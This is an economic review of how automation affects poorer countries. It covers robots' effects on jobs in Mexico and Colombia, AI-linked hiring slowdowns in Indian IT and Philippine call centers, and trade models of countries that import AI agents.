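*U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (2021), by Adriana Kugler and three colleagues, uses Colombian employment records from 2011 to 2016. Colombians in industries that were adding robots in the United States were less likely to have a formal job, earned less and were dismissed more often, especially in areas that had exported a lot to the United States. Going from one of the least exposed areas to one of the most exposed lowered the chance of formal employment by about 0.2 percent and wages by about 1.8 percent. For whole local labor markets, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The affected industries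 employ few Colombians, and cheaper American inputs may have helped other industries. The records cover only formal jobs, so a dismissed worker who starts selling food on the street no longer appears in them.

A newer version, *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025), follows 2.9 million workers from 2009 to 2016. Workers highly exposed to US robots earned 1.4 percent less in total than barely exposed workers, but did not work for significantly fewer years. Those who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided the loss. Workers who changed industry or moved to another area lost the most, although some may have done so because they were already in trouble.

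In the 2021 version, losses were worst in small and medium-sized firms, and women lost more than men. In the newer results, workers in large firms lost about twice as much pay as others, and the difference between men and women is not statistically significant. The findings for particular groups are therefore too inconsistent to rely on. Exports to the United States also fell mainly in the primary sector, which normally means farming and mining, where American firms use very few industrial robots. That is hard to reconcile with the explanation that American robots took over assembly work.

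### Can robots increase imports from poorer countries?

Robots can also bring foreign suppliers more orders if automated factories grow and need more parts. Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers (2018), in *Robots, Tasks and Trade*, compared many countries and industries over two decades. They based their instrument on the expectation that a country's incentive to buy robots should depend on its wages, how many of an industry's tasks robots can do, and the worldwide stock of robots, which reflects their price.

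A 10 percent increase in a rich country's robots per worker raised its imports from less developed countries by 6.1 percent, mostly of parts and components. It also raised exports to those countries by 11.8 percent, and net imports in the same industry fell by 5.7 percent. A Vietnamese factory that makes parts could gain orders while one that makes finished goods loses customers to imports made by robots. In a simulation of the world economy, wages and living standards in poorer countries may rise overall, partly because goods become cheaper, but this result is not a measurement of jobs.

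The pattern does not hold when the United States is considered alone. Faber points out that, in their American data, more robots did not lead to more imports from developing countries, and Spanish data suggest a reason.

Stapleton and Webb (2021), in *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. To estimate the causal effect of robots, they used the text of robot patents to identify when particular tasks could be automated. Firms that adopted robots imported more from lower-income countries and opened more subsidiaries there. Both robots and offshoring have large fixed costs, and the savings from robots helped firms that had not yet offshored to pay for offshoring. Those firms could then send abroad the tasks that robots could not do.

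In firms that were already offshoring, by contrast, robots did not change the value of imports from lower-income countries but lowered those countries' share of the firms' total imports. Robots in these firms replaced tasks that foreign workers had been doing. American manufacturers already had large operations in Mexico when robots spread, which may be why robots hurt Mexico but seem to have helped suppliers elsewhere. Stapleton and Webb add that firms with robots can take customers from firms without them, and in Spain the firms without robots bought a larger share of their imports from lower-income countries.

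Few of these studies measure jobs in the poorer countries, and higher imports do not prove that employment there rose. But Arias, César and colleagues (2024) argue in *Industrial automation as a driver of job creation* that automation creates jobs where firms have good opportunities to trade, because growing output raises demand for raw materials and standard parts.

### Which of these findings apply to AI?

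Job losses from AI would probably be as geographically uneven as those from robots. American robots affected only a seventh of Mexico's local labor markets, and mostly one occupation within them. Offshore customer support is also concentrated in a few places, so AI agents could have a similar effect. The Spanish results suggest that automation is most likely to replace foreign workers when firms have already sent abroad the tasks it can do. An American retailer that moved its customer support abroad before AI agents existed is in that position. Even so, the Spanish firms that had offshored first did not cut the value of their imports.

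The gains that robots brought to foreign suppliers are less likely to carry over to AI, since they came mainly from parts. A carmaker that uses robots for assembly still needs someone to make the seats, but a company whose AI agent handles complaints alone has no complaint work to send to a contractor in Manila.

Robots are expensive and must be installed on site, so they spread more slowly than AI agents, which firms can rent from abroad. Faber cites an estimate that installation adds 40 to 150 percent to a robot's purchase price. According to Leone, in *Global Robots*, ten multinationals make 90 percent of the world's robot sales, and they need to be near their customers to customize and maintain the machines. AI agents can also do service work that robots did not affect. In Colombia, more than 70 percent of formal jobs were in a category made up mostly of services, where American firms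 used almost no robots. For both reasons, the modest job losses from robots in Mexico and Colombia are a poor guide to how large or how fast the losses from AI could be.

Renting also lets a contractor in Manila use the same AI agents as its clients, and there is some evidence that automating in this way protects jobs. Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025), in *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, found that Chinese firms' own robots offset part of the job losses from slowing exports. But the Manila contractor would probably gain more from the agents than its staff would.

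Faber's method would be harder to use for AI. European robot use was a good instrument for American robot use because Europe buys little from Mexico. European AI use could not serve the same purpose in a study of India, because European companies outsource work there and their use of AI can eliminate Indian jobs directly. Economists would also need a count of AI agents by country and industry, like the robot counts that robot makers supply.

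## Is AI already reducing the service work that is sent abroad?

AI is probably already reducing hiring in the outsourcing industries of India and the Philippines, mostly of young people in routine jobs. Total employment has held up in both countries, and exports have kept growing. Weak demand and a correction after the pandemic also slowed hiring, and nobody has yet measured how much of the slowdown is due to AI.

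### How big are the two industries?

| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | about 5.4 million | about 1.9 million |
| Share of all jobs | about 1 percent | 3.7 percent (2024) |
| Exports | $221 billion (software services, year to March 2026) | $29 billion (digitally delivered services, 2023) |
| Size relative to GDP | about 8 percent (2019) | more than 8 percent |
| Main work | software and IT services | customer support and back-office work |

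The Indian job count comes from *The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* (2026), a study of Indian IT firms. The share of GDP comes from an older estimate that Copestake cites in *AI and Services-Led Growth*. The Philippine shares of jobs and exports come from *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* (Bjurman Bergman and Wang, 2025), a World Bank case study. Hiru News, a Sri Lankan news site, puts the Philippine industry's revenue at about $40 billion a year. Some of that revenue leaves the country because foreigners own most of the contact center firms and take profits home.

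The Philippines looks more vulnerable, since a larger share of its workers depends on the industry and more of them answer routine questions. Bjurman Bergman and Wang expect software firms to adapt more easily than call centers, because software firms can build and sell AI products.

### What did Indian IT firms report?

The Indian Council for Research on International Economic Relations (ICRIER), a think tank in Delhi, surveyed IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. *AI and Jobs* (Mishra, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) reports 651 responses from 620 firms. Of these, 65 percent said AI had reduced their hiring, 24 percent said it had increased it, and 11 percent saw no major change. Mishra and colleagues call this a moderation in hiring and found no evidence of mass job losses. Over the next two years, 44 percent expected no major change in their workforce, 28 percent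 expected it to grow, and 27 percent expected it to shrink.

More firms cut entry-level staff than mid-level or senior staff. Over the previous 24 months, 55 percent of firms had cut entry-level employment and 35 percent had increased it. For mid-level staff, 25 percent had cut and 42 percent had increased, while 82 percent reported no change in senior staff. The question about these levels did not mention AI, so some of the entry-level cuts may have had other causes, such as too little work.

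Mishra and colleagues were surprised to find that demand had grown most for the occupations that firms considered most exposed to AI, such as software developers and statisticians. They suggest that AI makes these workers more productive, which lets firms sell more. But they acknowledge that firms may be using AI first where demand is growing fastest. The survey also offered respondents a choice between a small and a large increase in demand but only one option for a decrease, so it could not distinguish small cuts from deep ones. Respondents most often named data entry and clerical work as the traditional roles that AI was phasing out across the industry, followed by manual software testing and entry-level programming. Demand for software developers can therefore grow while beginners find it harder to get a first job.

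The survey counts firms, not workers, so a company with 50 employees has the same weight as one with 50,000. This probably makes the results look too optimistic. Among firms with revenue of at least 5 billion rupees (about $53 million), 60 percent had cut entry-level staff and 20 percent had added some. In each smaller size group, at least 35 percent had added some. Only about one in ten of the people the researchers approached took part, and firms that had already closed could not answer. OpenAI, which sells AI to companies like these, supported the study.

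Mishra and colleagues also cite India's official labor force survey, in which employment in computer programming and consultancy rose from 3.8 million in 2021–22 to 5.2 million in 2023–24. The increase rules out a collapse in this employment in the first year and a half after ChatGPT's release, but the data end before AI agents became useful for long programming tasks.

### Did more exposed firms hire less?

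*The Most Exposed Sector Meets the Shock* uses company accounts instead of managers' opinions. It follows 13 listed Indian IT firms from the 2010 to the 2025 financial year, which gives 180 yearly observations. Each firm's exposure is the average of the task-based scores by Eloundou and colleagues across its lines of business. In simplified form, the study estimates

*y*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β₁(*E*ᵢ × *A*ₜ) + β₂(*E*ᵢ × *B*ₜ) + εᵢₜ

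Here *y*ᵢₜ is either net hiring or revenue per worker at firm *i* in year *t*, and *E*ᵢ is the firm's exposure in standard deviations. *A*ₜ switches from 0 to 1 after the spread of cloud computing and deep learning in 2015–16, and *B*ₜ does the same after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The term αᵢ removes lasting differences between firms, and γₜ removes anything that affects all firms equally in a given year. The coefficient β₂ measures how much more a firm's hiring changed after 2022 if it was one standard deviation more exposed.

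In the full data, one standard deviation more exposure slowed growth in staff by about 0.4 percentage points a year, or 400 people at a firm with 100,000 workers, but this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In the more reliable headcount data alone, the slowdown is about 3.9 percentage points, or 3,900 people, and is statistically significant. Revenue per worker rose by about 8 percent for each standard deviation of exposure, but this estimate is also imprecise. The study found no similar slowdown in hiring after 2016.

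The difference is larger in the unadjusted figures. Net hiring slowed from 8.3 to 3.1 percent a year at the highly exposed firms, but stayed near 7.7 percent at firms that do engineering research, which are less exposed.

Better data could well reveal an effect that errors in the full data had hidden, but with only 13 firms, one or two unusual companies can change the result. The two groups also have different clients. Engineering firms design products for manufacturers, while many of the big IT firms depend on banks and insurers. If banks cut their technology budgets after the pandemic and manufacturers did not, the exposed firms would have slowed their hiring even without AI.

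### What do company headcounts show?

The sharpest fall was at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest IT services company, where the workforce shrank from 613,069 to 593,314 between June and September 2025, according to The Tribune's *TCS workforce count dips by 20,000 in 2nd quarter*. The company's head of human resources said it had let go only about 6,000 people, mainly mid-level and senior staff for whom it could not find other roles, according to People Matters, a human resources magazine. A union accused TCS of playing down the cuts.

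Both numbers could be right. In 2026, TCS's IT services staff were leaving at a rate of 13.3 percent a year. At that rate, the whole company would lose about 20,000 people a quarter. If the rate was similar in 2025, TCS could have lost the other 14,000 workers by not replacing about two-thirds of those who left. Managers may still have pushed some of them to resign.

TCS has since grown again. It had 598,056 employees on 30 September 2026 (IANS, *TCS Q2 net profit jumps 4 pc to Rs 13,884 crore in FY27*, 2026), still about 15,000 fewer than in June 2025. It hired 10,000 graduates in the September quarter (Dhruvaraj, *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers*, 2026).

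India's five largest IT firms together added 16,055 employees between April and September 2026, up from 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees* (Das, 2026). Most of the increase is due to cuts at TCS in the September quarter of 2025, which lowered that year's total. If TCS had kept its workforce steady that quarter, the five firms would have added about 22,900 people in the 2025 period, more than they did in 2026. Gaurav Vasu of the research firm UnearthInsights told Das that the 2026 additions were not a sign of revival.

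Graduates made up 60 to 65 percent of the net new hires, and Das reports that TCS expects to hire 25,000 graduates and Infosys 20,000. The largest companies are still hiring beginners, but their plans don't show how many they would have hired without AI.

### How can exports grow while hiring stalls?

Outsourcing firms have traditionally charged clients by the number of people assigned to them. Some now charge for the result, such as a working piece of software or a resolved complaint, which weakens the link between exports and jobs.

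Suppose an American insurer pays a contractor in Bengaluru $40,000 a year for each of 100 programmers, or $4 million in total, and AI lets 70 programmers do the same work. If the contractor charges by headcount, its revenue falls to $2.8 million, so it has good reason to adopt AI slowly. If it instead charges $3.6 million for the finished work, the insurer saves $400,000. The contractor loses that $400,000 in revenue but saves $750,000 by employing 30 fewer programmers, if each costs it $25,000 a year. Its profit therefore rises as long as the AI costs less than $350,000 a year.

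The other 30 programmers can then work for new clients. When all 100 are busy again, the contractor earns about $5.1 million, 29 percent more than before, without hiring anyone. It needs to hire only if demand grows further.

The client decides how much of the saving from AI the contractor keeps. Bjurman Bergman and Wang report that clients often require contractors to guarantee lower costs every year, and that a client may insist on a much lower price once it knows that AI does the work. If the client paid per worker instead, the savings would also go to the client, and the contractor would keep none.

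Indian data fit this mechanism. *Jobs, AI, and Trade* (Ohnsorge 2026), a World Bank presentation, finds that AI adoption in South Asian outsourcing rose quickly after ChatGPT's release, while job postings fell relative to other work and India's computer services exports surged. India's software exports were still growing in the year to March 2026. However, there is little public data on how many contracts have changed their pricing. Exports could also outgrow hiring because wages and fees rose, or because clients did more of the work in their own Indian offices.

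The large contractors are now growing slowly. In the September quarter of 2026, revenue adjusted for exchange rates rose by 2.3 percent from the previous quarter at HCLTech, 1.2 percent at Infosys and 0.5 percent at TCS, and was flat at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026). TCS reported AI revenue of $3.1 billion a year, about a tenth of its sales, but companies define AI revenue differently.

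### Why did job postings fall in the Philippines while employment grew?

By 2024, job postings for call center and IT workers in the Philippines had fallen by more than half since the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT was released, Bjurman Bergman and Wang found. Postings for shop assistants rose over the same period. Yet the industry association's count of jobs has since grown by about 4 percent.

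One likely reason is that most hiring replaces people who leave, and call centers lose staff quickly. A center with 1,000 workers that loses 40 percent of them a year and grows by 5 percent must hire 450. If only 20 percent leave, it can grow just as fast by hiring 250. Some Filipino firms told the World Bank team that new hires quit less often after AI-based training, and workers also tend to stay when there are fewer openings elsewhere. A fall in postings therefore overstates the loss of jobs, though fewer openings still make it harder for young people to start.

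In an industry survey cited by Bjurman Bergman and Wang, two-thirds of Philippine firms were implementing AI, but only 8 percent reported job losses because of it and 13 percent reported job gains. Firms told Bjurman Bergman and Wang that AI could summarize each call, saving 30 to 60 seconds, and that agents trained with it became proficient 20 percent faster. Clients' old computer systems and poor data slowed further automation, and many clients did not want to pay for it upfront. Even so, some firms expected AI to take over up to half of simple calls within three years, and others worried that the industry was in denial.

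If simple calls disappear, the remaining ones will demand more skill. Only about 15 percent of applicants get a job in the industry today, and that share could fall. AI can also move work between countries without automating it. Software that makes an agent sound American could help Filipinos who now fail the interview, but it could also help lower-wage countries compete for the same contracts.

Using 28 million listings, the World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* (2025) found that listings for the jobs most exposed to AI and easiest for it to replace fell by about 20 percent relative to other jobs in the region after ChatGPT's release. Listings for call center agents fell by 24 percent relative to those for machine operators. Listings for equally exposed jobs where people remain essential, such as teaching and law, did not fall behind.

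AI had weakened demand for some Indian office workers even before ChatGPT. *AI and Services-Led Growth*, by Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues, studied job ads from that period on India's largest jobs website and found that offices that sought more AI skills advertised fewer other jobs and offered lower pay. The decline was largest for managers and professionals, so it differs from the recent losses among beginners.

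### What happened to online freelancers?

Freelancers on global platforms lost work soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) compared posts on a large platform for jobs that AI can do, mainly writing and coding, with posts for jobs that need manual skills. After ChatGPT's release, posts for the first group fell by 21 percent relative to the second. Image-generating AI similarly cut posts for image work by 17 percent.

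The evidence from freelancing is fairly direct, because clients hire freelancers for short jobs and can stop at any time. Many of these jobs also consist of one task, so AI can replace the whole job, whereas a call center agent usually does several tasks. Freelancing is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect on outsourcing companies.

Freelancers who still found work may have done better. Bjurman Bergman and Wang cite a study of the platform Upwork in which earnings per contract rose by 11.5 percent, perhaps because the small, simple jobs had disappeared.

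The fall in posts does not show which countries' freelancers lost the work. Writers in Manila may have lost more than writers in Chicago, because charging less is little advantage against AI that costs almost nothing. Or they may have gained, because AI can polish the English of people who write it as a second language. Platforms could answer this because they know where clients and freelancers live.

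### Could something other than AI explain the slowdown?

Weak client demand explains the TCS cuts better than AI does. According to Outlook Business' *TCS Q2 Remains Flat*, the company's revenue, adjusted for exchange rates, fell in each of the three quarters before the cuts. In the quarter of the cuts, revenue was 3.3 percent lower than a year earlier, and TCS reduced its staff by 3.2 percent. If AI had let fewer people do the same work at the same price, revenue per worker would have risen. But AI may have helped weaken revenue, since clients who know about AI can demand lower prices.

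The pandemic affects almost all the comparisons. Companies moved work online in 2020 and 2021, and Indian IT firms grew at double-digit rates before slowing to single digits, so measurements from late 2022 start near the peak of a boom. Call centers probably grew more than factories during that boom, so their job listings might have fallen behind those for machine operators even without AI.

American policy may also have played a part. Since 2022, US companies have had to spread the tax deduction for software development abroad over 15 years, which makes it more expensive to hire Indian programmers. The rule began less than a year before ChatGPT's release, so it could explain some of the fall in software postings, but not the fall in call center postings, because it doesn't cover customer support. In September 2025 the US government announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which Indian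 firms use to send staff to American clients. The fee came almost three years after postings began to fall, so it didn't start the decline, and it may lead clients to send more work to India.

Some clients have opened their own offices in India, known as global capability centers. If an American bank moves 500 programming jobs from TCS to its own office in Bengaluru, TCS shrinks without India losing any jobs. Mishra and colleagues included such centers in their survey but did not measure how much work had moved to them. These moves could explain slow hiring at the big contractors, but not the fall in job listings, since the centers also advertise their openings.

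Managers may also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. ICRIER's figure of 65 percent depends on managers' own explanations, and about nine in ten of the same firms had trained no more than a quarter of their staff in AI in the past year. Staff can use AI without training, but such limited training makes it doubtful that AI alone had slowed hiring at two-thirds of firms.

AI explains some of the evidence better than the other explanations do. The pandemic boom and weak demand would explain a broad fall in hiring, but it is harder to see why they would hurt routine jobs more than jobs that are equally exposed to AI but need a person, or writing and coding more than other freelance work. AI is therefore probably one cause of the slowdown, though its contribution could be small or large.

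| Explanation | What the data should show if it is important |
|---|---|
| AI replaces offshore workers | Clients that adopt AI cut the hours they buy by more than similar clients that don't |
| Weak client demand | Clients order less of everything, including work that AI cannot do |
| Correction after the pandemic | The firms that grew most in 2020–22 slow down most, whatever their exposure to AI |
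| US tax and visa policy | Contracts with American clients shrink relative to those with European clients |
| Clients' own offshore centers | Jobs at these centers grow by about as much as jobs at contractors shrink |
| AI as an excuse | Firms that blame AI for cuts do not produce more per worker afterward |

Contract records would be the most useful source. For each client, researchers would need the hours it bought, the price and the volume of work done, which contractors know but rarely publish by client. They would also need the date when the client began to use AI agents, which only the client knows. India's provident fund, a retirement scheme that records contributions for most formal private-sector workers, could show whether graduates who would once have joined TCS now work at a client's own office or have no formal job.

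## What do economic models predict for whole countries?

Most models of the world economy predict that AI will raise average income in nearly every country over the next decade, but by more in rich countries than in poor ones. The most detailed of them assumes that everyone who loses a job finds another. In a model where paid work can disappear, a country that buys its AI agents from abroad can end up poorer, depending mostly on what it pays for them and how much its exports grow.

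The data from India and the Philippines mostly compare some firms or jobs with others, so they cannot show the effect on a whole country. When an American retailer cancels a contract in Manila, the effect on the Philippines also depends on whether the support staff find other work and how much cheaper AI makes the goods that Filipinos import. Economists combine such effects in general equilibrium models, in which prices, wages and trade adjust until supply matches demand in every market. These models rely on assumptions where data are missing, so the assumptions matter as much as the results.

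### How does the OECD's trade model work?

Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Meets Trade*, estimate how much AI will add to income per person over ten years in the G20 countries and the members of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries where four of the five economists work. They begin with the productivity of each industry:

productivity gain = gain per task × exposure × rise in adoption

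The assumed gain per task is 30 percent, the average of the three most precise estimates from experiments in which workers used AI. Exposure is the share of an industry's tasks that AI could greatly speed up, according to the 2023 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Adoption is the share of firms that regularly use AI in their core business. It now averages about 4 percent in the OECD, ranging from about 0.2 percent in Mexico to 7 percent in Ireland. In the central scenario, adoption follows the path of computers and the internet, which about 40 percent of American firms used ten years after the breakthrough.

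Suppose AI could speed up half of the tasks in an industry. If adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity grows by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6 percent over the decade. If adoption rises by only 5 points, productivity grows by 0.75 percent. Countries with the same industries can therefore gain very different amounts.

These gains are then the inputs to a model of 76 countries with 45 industries each. Input-output tables for 2019 show what every industry buys from every other, at home and abroad. If AI makes New York banks more productive, their fees fall. A Mexican carmaker that uses those banks has lower costs, and a Canadian who buys the car pays less. Buyers switch toward the producers whose prices fell most, and workers move between industries until supply matches demand again in every market.

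In the central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to the growth of real income per person. After ten years, that would leave income about 1 percent higher in the countries that gain least and about 10 percent higher in those that gain most. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of this range, and the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg are near the top. AI adds 0.03 to 0.4 points a year if it spreads as slowly as electricity did, and 0.2 to 1.2 points if it spreads as fast as mobile phones did.

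The fast scenario now looks at least as plausible as the central one. Business use of AI rose by about half between 2024 and 2025 in both the European Union and the United States, and Filippucci and colleagues calculate that adoption would reach about 60 percent in ten years if it stayed on that path. The estimates of task gains and the exposure ratings also predate today's AI agents, so they probably understate what AI can do.

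The estimates for India are much less reliable. A prediction based on India's infrastructure, skills and innovation puts adoption at 0.04 percent of firms, while surveys that put Indian adoption 50 percent above the American level imply 9.3 percent. The economists mostly discuss results based on the higher figure, which give India a gain of 0.4 to 1 point a year.

### Can a country gain from AI that others use?

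A country's gain from AI comes partly from its own firms' productivity and partly from cheaper imports. Imports account for up to half of the total gain in central and eastern Europe, and for more than half in some Latin American countries. Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica also lose customers to countries that adopt AI faster, which offsets some of their gain from cheaper imports.

To estimate how much a country could gain from AI through imports alone, Filippucci and colleagues modelled each country as the only one not to adopt it. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 percentage points a year, or 0.3 percent of income after a decade. Its imports became cheaper, but its exporters lost sales to more productive rivals, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

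The loss of competitiveness was largest in countries that sell what AI makes cheaper. Britain, which exports financial services, and Israel, which exports computer services, each lost about 0.2 points a year, about a quarter of what they gain in the central scenario. Oil and metal exporters such as Norway and Australia also lost a lot, because their customers can easily buy the same goods elsewhere.

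None of these numbers reflect job losses, because the model holds the share of people in work constant. If Turkish plastics makers don't adopt AI and lose customers to foreign firms that do, the model assumes their workers move straight into other industries. Filippucci and colleagues justify this assumption by their ten-year horizon. But in the American regions that competed with Chinese imports, the share of adults in work was still lower nineteen years after 2000.

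The assumption matters most where the predicted gain is small. If wages make up 60 percent of a country's income, permanently losing 0.5 percent of its jobs would roughly cancel a gain of 0.3 percent. The model also omits the most direct threat to Manila, which is that multinational firms could use AI to move customer service back to their home countries.

### What happens to a country that imports its AI agents?

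Levy Yeyati's model describes a single country where people can end up without paid work. The country has three kinds of business. The tradable sector sells at a world price that the country cannot influence, while local services, such as accounting, sell only at home. Firms in both can hand tasks to foreign AI agents. Construction, care and similar work still needs people and can take in some of those who lose their jobs elsewhere.

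Wages fall as displaced workers look for new jobs, but not below the reservation wage, the lowest pay people will accept. Suppose clerks in São Paulo earn $6 an hour and nobody will work for less than $5. As AI agents take over the first tasks, the wage drops toward $5 and everyone still has work. Once it reaches $5, employers have no reason to hire the next displaced clerk, and paid hours fall.

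The price of an agent depends on how the buyer and the foreign supplier divide the saving:

*P* = ζ*H* + (1 − ζ)*c*

Here *H* is the cost of having a person do the task, *c* is the supplier's cost of running the agent, and ζ is the supplier's share of the saving. If a person costs $10, the agent costs $2 to run, and the supplier gets a quarter of the $8 saving, the price is $4. The Brazilian firm saves $6.

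The country must pay that $4 in foreign currency. Without foreign borrowing, the tradable sector has to produce what residents buy plus enough to pay for the agents. If its output doesn't grow, each dollar spent on agents leaves residents with one dollar less of tradables. In the model, tradables stay at about 36 percent of Brazilians' spending, so total spending has to fall by about $2.75 for every dollar sent abroad. Brazilians then also buy fewer haircuts, and hairdressers lose hours even though agents can't cut hair.

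Exporters that use agents can earn the currency to pay for them, but firms with only local clients cannot. In the model, once wages have reached the floor, adding agents in local services therefore always lowers the country's income if nothing else changes, while adding them in the tradable sector can raise it.

Levy Yeyati calculates how large the supplier's share can be before more agents reduce a country's value added, which is what it produces minus what it pays for imported agents, measured at the starting prices. In Brazil, more agents reduce value added if the share is above about 0.15 in local services or about 0.66 in tradables, however little the agents cost to run. Value added rises if agents cost less than about 15 percent of what a person costs in local services, or about 66 percent in tradables.

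### How much would Brazil's exports have to grow?

Levy Yeyati also gives a formula for the growth in tradable output that would keep national income unchanged, starting from no agents:

*G* = (1 + (γₙ / γₜ) × βₙ*m*ₙ) / (1 − βₜ*m*ₜ)

The subscripts t and n stand for tradables and local services. *G* is tradable output relative to its old level, γ is the share of household spending that goes to each sector, and *m* is the share of each sector's tasks that agents do. β is the share of a sector's revenue, after other inputs, that pays for tasks. For Brazil, γₙ is 0.354, γₜ is 0.364, βₙ is 0.494 and βₜ is 0.583.

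If agents do a quarter of the tasks in local services and none in tradables, *G* is 1 + 0.973 × 0.494 × 0.25, or 1.12, so tradable output must grow by 12 percent. If agents also do a quarter of the tasks in tradables, *G* is 1.12 divided by 0.854, or 1.31. The required growth rises to 31 percent because foreign suppliers now receive part of the export revenue too. Mexico needs less growth because a much smaller part of its tradable revenue pays for tasks.

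| Share of tasks that agents do | Growth in tradable output needed, Brazil | Growth needed, Mexico |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter in local services only | 12 percent | 10 percent |
| A quarter in both sectors | 31 percent | 16 percent |
| Half in both sectors | 75 percent | 35 percent |

Agents also help bring about this growth by making tradables cheaper to produce. In the model, Brazil's tradable output grows by 31 percent if agents do a quarter of the tasks at about 46 percent of what people cost. Mexico's target is lower but harder to reach, because its output responds less to lower costs. Agents there would have to cost less than a tenth as much as people. This difference depends on a rough measure of how easily Mexican producers can expand, and Mexico does considerably better with a measure taken from American factories.

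Even if Brazil reaches the 31 percent and its income stays unchanged, paid hours fall by about 9 percent because a smaller share of that income goes to wages. If agents do a quarter of local-service tasks and tradable output does not grow, income falls by about 11 percent and paid hours by about 14 percent.

In that last case, local services also become cheaper, so consumption falls by only about 5 percent if agents cost half as much as people, and rises by about 2 percent if they cost a tenth as much. Income falls by 11 percent either way. These are averages, and there is a large difference between the owner of the accounting firm, who buys the cheaper services and keeps a profit, and the clerk without a wage.

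All these figures describe a scenario. Nobody has measured what share of Brazilian tasks agents do, what suppliers pay to run them or where the reservation wage lies, and the spending shares date from 2014. The result also depends on the wage floor. If wages can keep falling until everyone has work, using cheaper agents raises value added at constant prices. If wages start well above the floor, they can fall to offset part of the shock before any hours are lost, and in some of Levy Yeyati's comparisons consumption then never falls.

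### Who keeps the savings from AI?

Filippucci and colleagues assume that competition forces AI suppliers to pass productivity gains on to their customers. Some price data support this assumption. Levy Yeyati cites the Stanford AI Index, which found that the price of using a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, or pieces of text, in two years. But a firm that wants an agent to handle refunds pays for a finished task, which may take a newer model and many tokens.

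*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a foreign AI supplier that faces little competition. The supplier can charge firms a usage fee for each unit of work and an access fee to use the AI at all, and the money from both fees leaves the country. A higher usage fee raises the price of what firms sell. A higher access fee reduces the number of firms the market can support, so customers have less choice.

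The supplier can raise its fees until firms would do just as well without AI. Suppose a product costs $10 to make by the old method, while making it with AI takes $2 of skilled labor plus a usage fee. If there is no access fee, the supplier can charge a usage fee of up to $8 per unit. The product then still costs $10, so customers gain nothing, while the workers who used to make it need other jobs and $8 per unit goes abroad. If the supplier also charges an access fee as large as the firm's other fixed costs, it can charge a usage fee of only about $5, assuming customers switch fairly readily between firms (an elasticity of 3). If a government capped only the access fee, the supplier could therefore raise the usage fee again.

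Firms adopt AI on these terms because each considers only its own costs, not the fees that leave the country or the lower wages that displaced workers accept in other jobs. Those lower wages slightly limit what the supplier can charge, because they make it cheaper for firms to return to the old method.

In Athey and Scott Morton's main model, a small increase in the price of AI brings back no jobs, although economists often expect firms to rehire some workers when the machines that replaced them become more expensive. No jobs return because a firm in the model adopts AI for either all of the displaced workers' tasks or none of them. Displaced workers can then lose twice, first when cheap AI pushes down their wages, and again when the supplier raises its fees and goods become more expensive. If the supplier charges little, the country as a whole usually gains, although displaced workers typically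 still lose.

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) agree that expensive AI is a poor way to protect workers, because raising its price further would hurt consumers and protect workers only modestly. But they also find that concerns about inequality and stability grow when AI suppliers compete harder, so stronger competition does not solve the workers' problem.

A supplier's power can also grow over time. If Brazilian firms stop training accountants, going back to human work becomes more expensive. In Levy Yeyati's earlier formula, raising the cost of human work from $10 to $14 lifts the agent's price from $4 to $5 at contract renewal, even though the agent costs no more to run. No single firm can prevent this, because the supply of skills depends on the whole industry, but a rival supplier can if switching to it is cheap enough.

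### Would displaced workers move into informal jobs?

A reservation wage fits a country with unemployment benefits better than one like Honduras, where most work is informal. Montes-Rojas and colleagues model an economy in which half of all work is informal. Formal firms sell tradables and use imported AI, while informal ones sell local services and use only labor. Workers move freely between the two kinds of firm, so nobody stays unemployed.

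One simulation lowers the price of AI by 1 percent and follows the economy for five years. The effect on formal employment depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with AI when AI becomes cheaper. In the main version, formal employment falls only if this elasticity is above about 1.35. The threshold is higher than 1 because cheaper AI also lets formal firms invest, expand and hire. If households switch easily between formal and informal goods, it rises to about 1.88.

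In Levy Yeyati's model, real wages can rise even when formal jobs disappear. Displaced workers push down informal pay, but formal firms produce more, household income grows, and people spend part of it on informal services. The country's foreign debt also shrinks, because the growth in formal output outweighs the cost of importing AI. This outcome is close to the model's best case, in which exports grow enough to pay for the AI agents, and it is less likely where exporters are slow to expand.

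There is no direct estimate of this elasticity for AI in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues consider values between 0.8 and 1.6 plausible, so formal jobs could grow or shrink. Their method works best for small changes, but the cost of AI models of a given quality has fallen by about 80 percent in two years. Formal and informal work pay the same in their model, but in reality a clerk who became a street vendor would probably earn less and lose any health insurance that came with the job.

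### Would poorer countries gain less, or lose?

Multi-country models mostly predict that poorer countries will gain less from AI. In the IMF working paper *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Their model combines how exposed a country's industries are to AI, how well prepared the country is to use it, and whether it can get the necessary data and technology. Better preparation and access narrow the gap but probably don't close it.

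Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the short run in *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, using data on 56 economies and 16 industries. Industries that rely on knowledge and skilled labor gain most, and emerging economies have fewer of them. The OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) adds that many poorer countries lack digital infrastructure, education and finance for AI.

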